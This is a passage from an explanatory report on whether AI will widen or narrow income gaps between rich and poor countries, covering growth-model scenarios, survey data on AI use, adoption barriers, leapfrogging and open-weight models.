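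Latham-Proença agrees that his assumption is probably too optimistic, but replies that a lower ceiling on automation in poor countries would strengthen the case for helping them catch up. That is true, but a lower ceiling could also widen the ratio between leaders' and followers' incomes indefinitely, as in the logistic model of imitation, whereas a delay widens it only for a time. For example, if the leaders automate everything and grow at 18 per cent, while a follower automates only three-quarters of its remaining tasks and grows at 12 per cent, the ratio would double about every twelve years for as long as those rates lasted.

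The model stops after 25 years, and Latham-Proença describes four possible futures after that. In the first, growth stays high everywhere and the ratio stays at about five. In the second, the boost fades in the leading countries while followers are still growing fast, so the followers close the gap the delay had opened. In the third, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio keeps rising. In the fourth, poorer countries outgrow the leaders and catch up while growth is still high.

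He considers the fourth future the best but does not want to rely on it. It would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, but in his model most of the gains come from expensive machines. In the third, he thinks the leaders might use their power to make their advantage permanent, or wealth might become so great that the differences stopped mattering.

In the first future, a poor country might still close the gap by its own efforts. The 18 per cent growth rate comes from an economy that invests 56 per cent of its output, where each year a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output and a tenth of the machines wear out. A country that invested 66 per cent would grow at 23 per cent and make up a fivefold difference in about 32 years, if it could buy the machines and run them as productively as the leaders do.

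### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, this share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North (roughly the rich countries) and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) gave 24.7 per cent for the North and 14.1 per cent for the South in the second half of 2025.

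The gap between the North and the South widened from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but the North's level stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. At its recent pace, the South would need nearly four years to reach the North's current level.

These estimates come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, as The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) points out. Microsoft adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, but the figures are probably least reliable where people mostly go online by phone. Schindler and colleagues put AI use at about 30 per cent in North America, 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 8 per cent in South Asia, but they also use Microsoft's 2025 data, so their figures don't independently confirm these estimates.

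*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank study by Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), estimated that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The relative gap is even larger across whole populations, because a smaller share of people in poorer countries use the internet.

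AI use at work matters more for a country's output than personal use. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that most workplaces in poorer countries hardly use AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, however, finds that adoption by firms in developing countries has surged to match the American rate, although these countries still lag overall and the gaps are wider for complex uses. Some firms may have reached the American level in simple tasks such as writing and translation without changing how they produce goods or services.

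### From access to output

Imam and Temple, who found that countries rarely leave the lowest productivity group, argue that the main divide between countries will be in their ability to turn AI into output, which they call a "conversion gap". They compare AI with the tractors that African countries imported in earlier decades. Importing tractors was easier than providing the credit, fuel and repair shops that farmers needed to use them, so many stood idle. Others stood idle because they were unprofitable on small farms with cheap labour.

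In their account, AI can raise productivity at the frontier, make skilled workers more productive, or make it easier to learn a technique and adapt it to local conditions. The first two can make every country richer, but only the third directly helps poor ones catch up.

Imam and Temple illustrate the difference by changing the odds that a country moves up in their productivity ranking. In one scenario, AI improves the odds for all countries. In another, it improves them only for countries that already have relatively high human capital.

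| Scenario | Mean time to leave the lowest productivity group | Share of countries in that group after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Past odds continue | 44 years | 48.2% |
| AI helps all countries move up | 29 years | 34.0% |
| AI helps mainly the better-prepared countries | 59 years | 54.5% |

The size of these changes is assumed, so the scenarios are not forecasts. The argument has good historical support, though. Electric motors, for example, raised factory productivity most after owners rearranged their factories around them, not when a motor simply replaced a steam engine.

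*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), similarly argues that AI could widen the gaps between countries in Asia and the Pacific, as the industrial revolution did, unless governments act. Average income in Singapore is nearly 200 times that in Afghanistan. About a quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. UNDP warns against repeating One Laptop per Child. That programme gave schools laptops without enough trained teachers, suitable lessons or reliable internet, and many of the laptops went unused.

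This evidence shows that countries are starting from very different positions, but not that the gaps between them must grow. Countries differed enormously in 1990 too, and poorer ones gained on richer ones soon afterwards. UNDP expects disruption to fall hardest on the least prepared people, whereas the World Bank finds that ChatGPT has so far displaced jobs much more in high-income countries. Poor countries gain less from AI because it can do fewer of their jobs, and they may be safer from disruption for the same reason.

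### Skipping a stage

The first reason for optimism is that AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. By the World Bank's figures, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Within six months of its launch, ChatGPT was getting half its traffic from middle-income countries, though that is less than their share of the world's population.

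Developing countries have sometimes skipped an expensive stage that rich countries went through, a pattern economists call leapfrogging. Much of Africa went straight to mobile phones without building a full network of landlines. Kenya's M-Pesa service then let people, including many whom banks had never served, send money by phone. In the Indian state of Kerala, fishermen used mobile phones to find the best market before landing their catch.

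Each of these technologies provided a cheap substitute for something scarce, such as telephone lines, bank branches or news about prices. AI might similarly substitute for scarce doctors, teachers and engineers. The Coefficient Giving essay gives the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers and might use AI instead. Schindler and colleagues report that AI farming advice, some of it delivered by text message, has already raised yields and incomes by more than 10 per cent in some projects.

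The spread of mobile phones is also a warning, because it did not lead to general catch-up. Latham-Proença cites World Bank figures showing that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 0.3 per cent a year between 2016 and 2024, while mobile money was booming. The phones were useful, but they did not provide electricity, factories or good government.

Open-weight models remove one possible obstacle, because a company or government can adapt them to local languages and keep using them even if foreign suppliers withdraw their services. The World Bank finds that adapting AI costs far less than building it, but that the share of important new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. Microsoft reports that better support for non-European languages is already helping some Asian countries catch up in AI use.

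Poor countries could also gain from AI they don't use. If automated factories abroad made electric cars and medicines very cheap, people in Mali could buy more with the same income. Latham-Proença replies that they would still need income to buy these things, and that richer countries could afford more. But his model leaves out trade, so it may understate how much living standards would rise. A country that exports the metals needed to build robots could do especially well. He is less hopeful about other exports, because he expects automated factories in rich countries to compete with low-wage manufacturing.

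### Research or deployment?

How widely a country uses AI has little to do with whether it does the research. In the second quarter of 2026, 33 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI, which ranked it 21st in the world. The figure was more than 70 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 64 per cent in Singapore and close to 50 per cent in Norway, Ireland and France. None of these countries is a leader in frontier AI research. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2024 and about $50 billion into AI in the whole European Union, yet several EU countries use AI more widely than the United States.

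A lack of AI researchers is not among Latham-Proença's four reasons for the delay. In his model, most countries would lose little by using slightly older AI. If a country had to rely on AI six months behind the frontier, its delay would grow from 10 years to 10.5, and its income at the end would be about 8 per cent lower. The ten-year delay itself cuts income by 80 per cent.

If a foreign government blocks access to the best models, a country without its own frontier laboratory has to rely on models that others still sell or release openly. Much of the profit from AI may also go to the countries that own the leading companies, even if every country uses AI equally well. And if automated research makes the frontier advance faster, a country loses more from each year it delays using AI.

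A poor country can do little about how fast the frontier moves, but it can shorten its own delay in adopting new technology. Building power stations, training managers and making credit cheaper would all help, though these can take decades. Low wages also delay adoption, because they make robots less worth buying, but no government would want to keep wages high just to encourage automation, and wages will rise anyway as the country gets richer.
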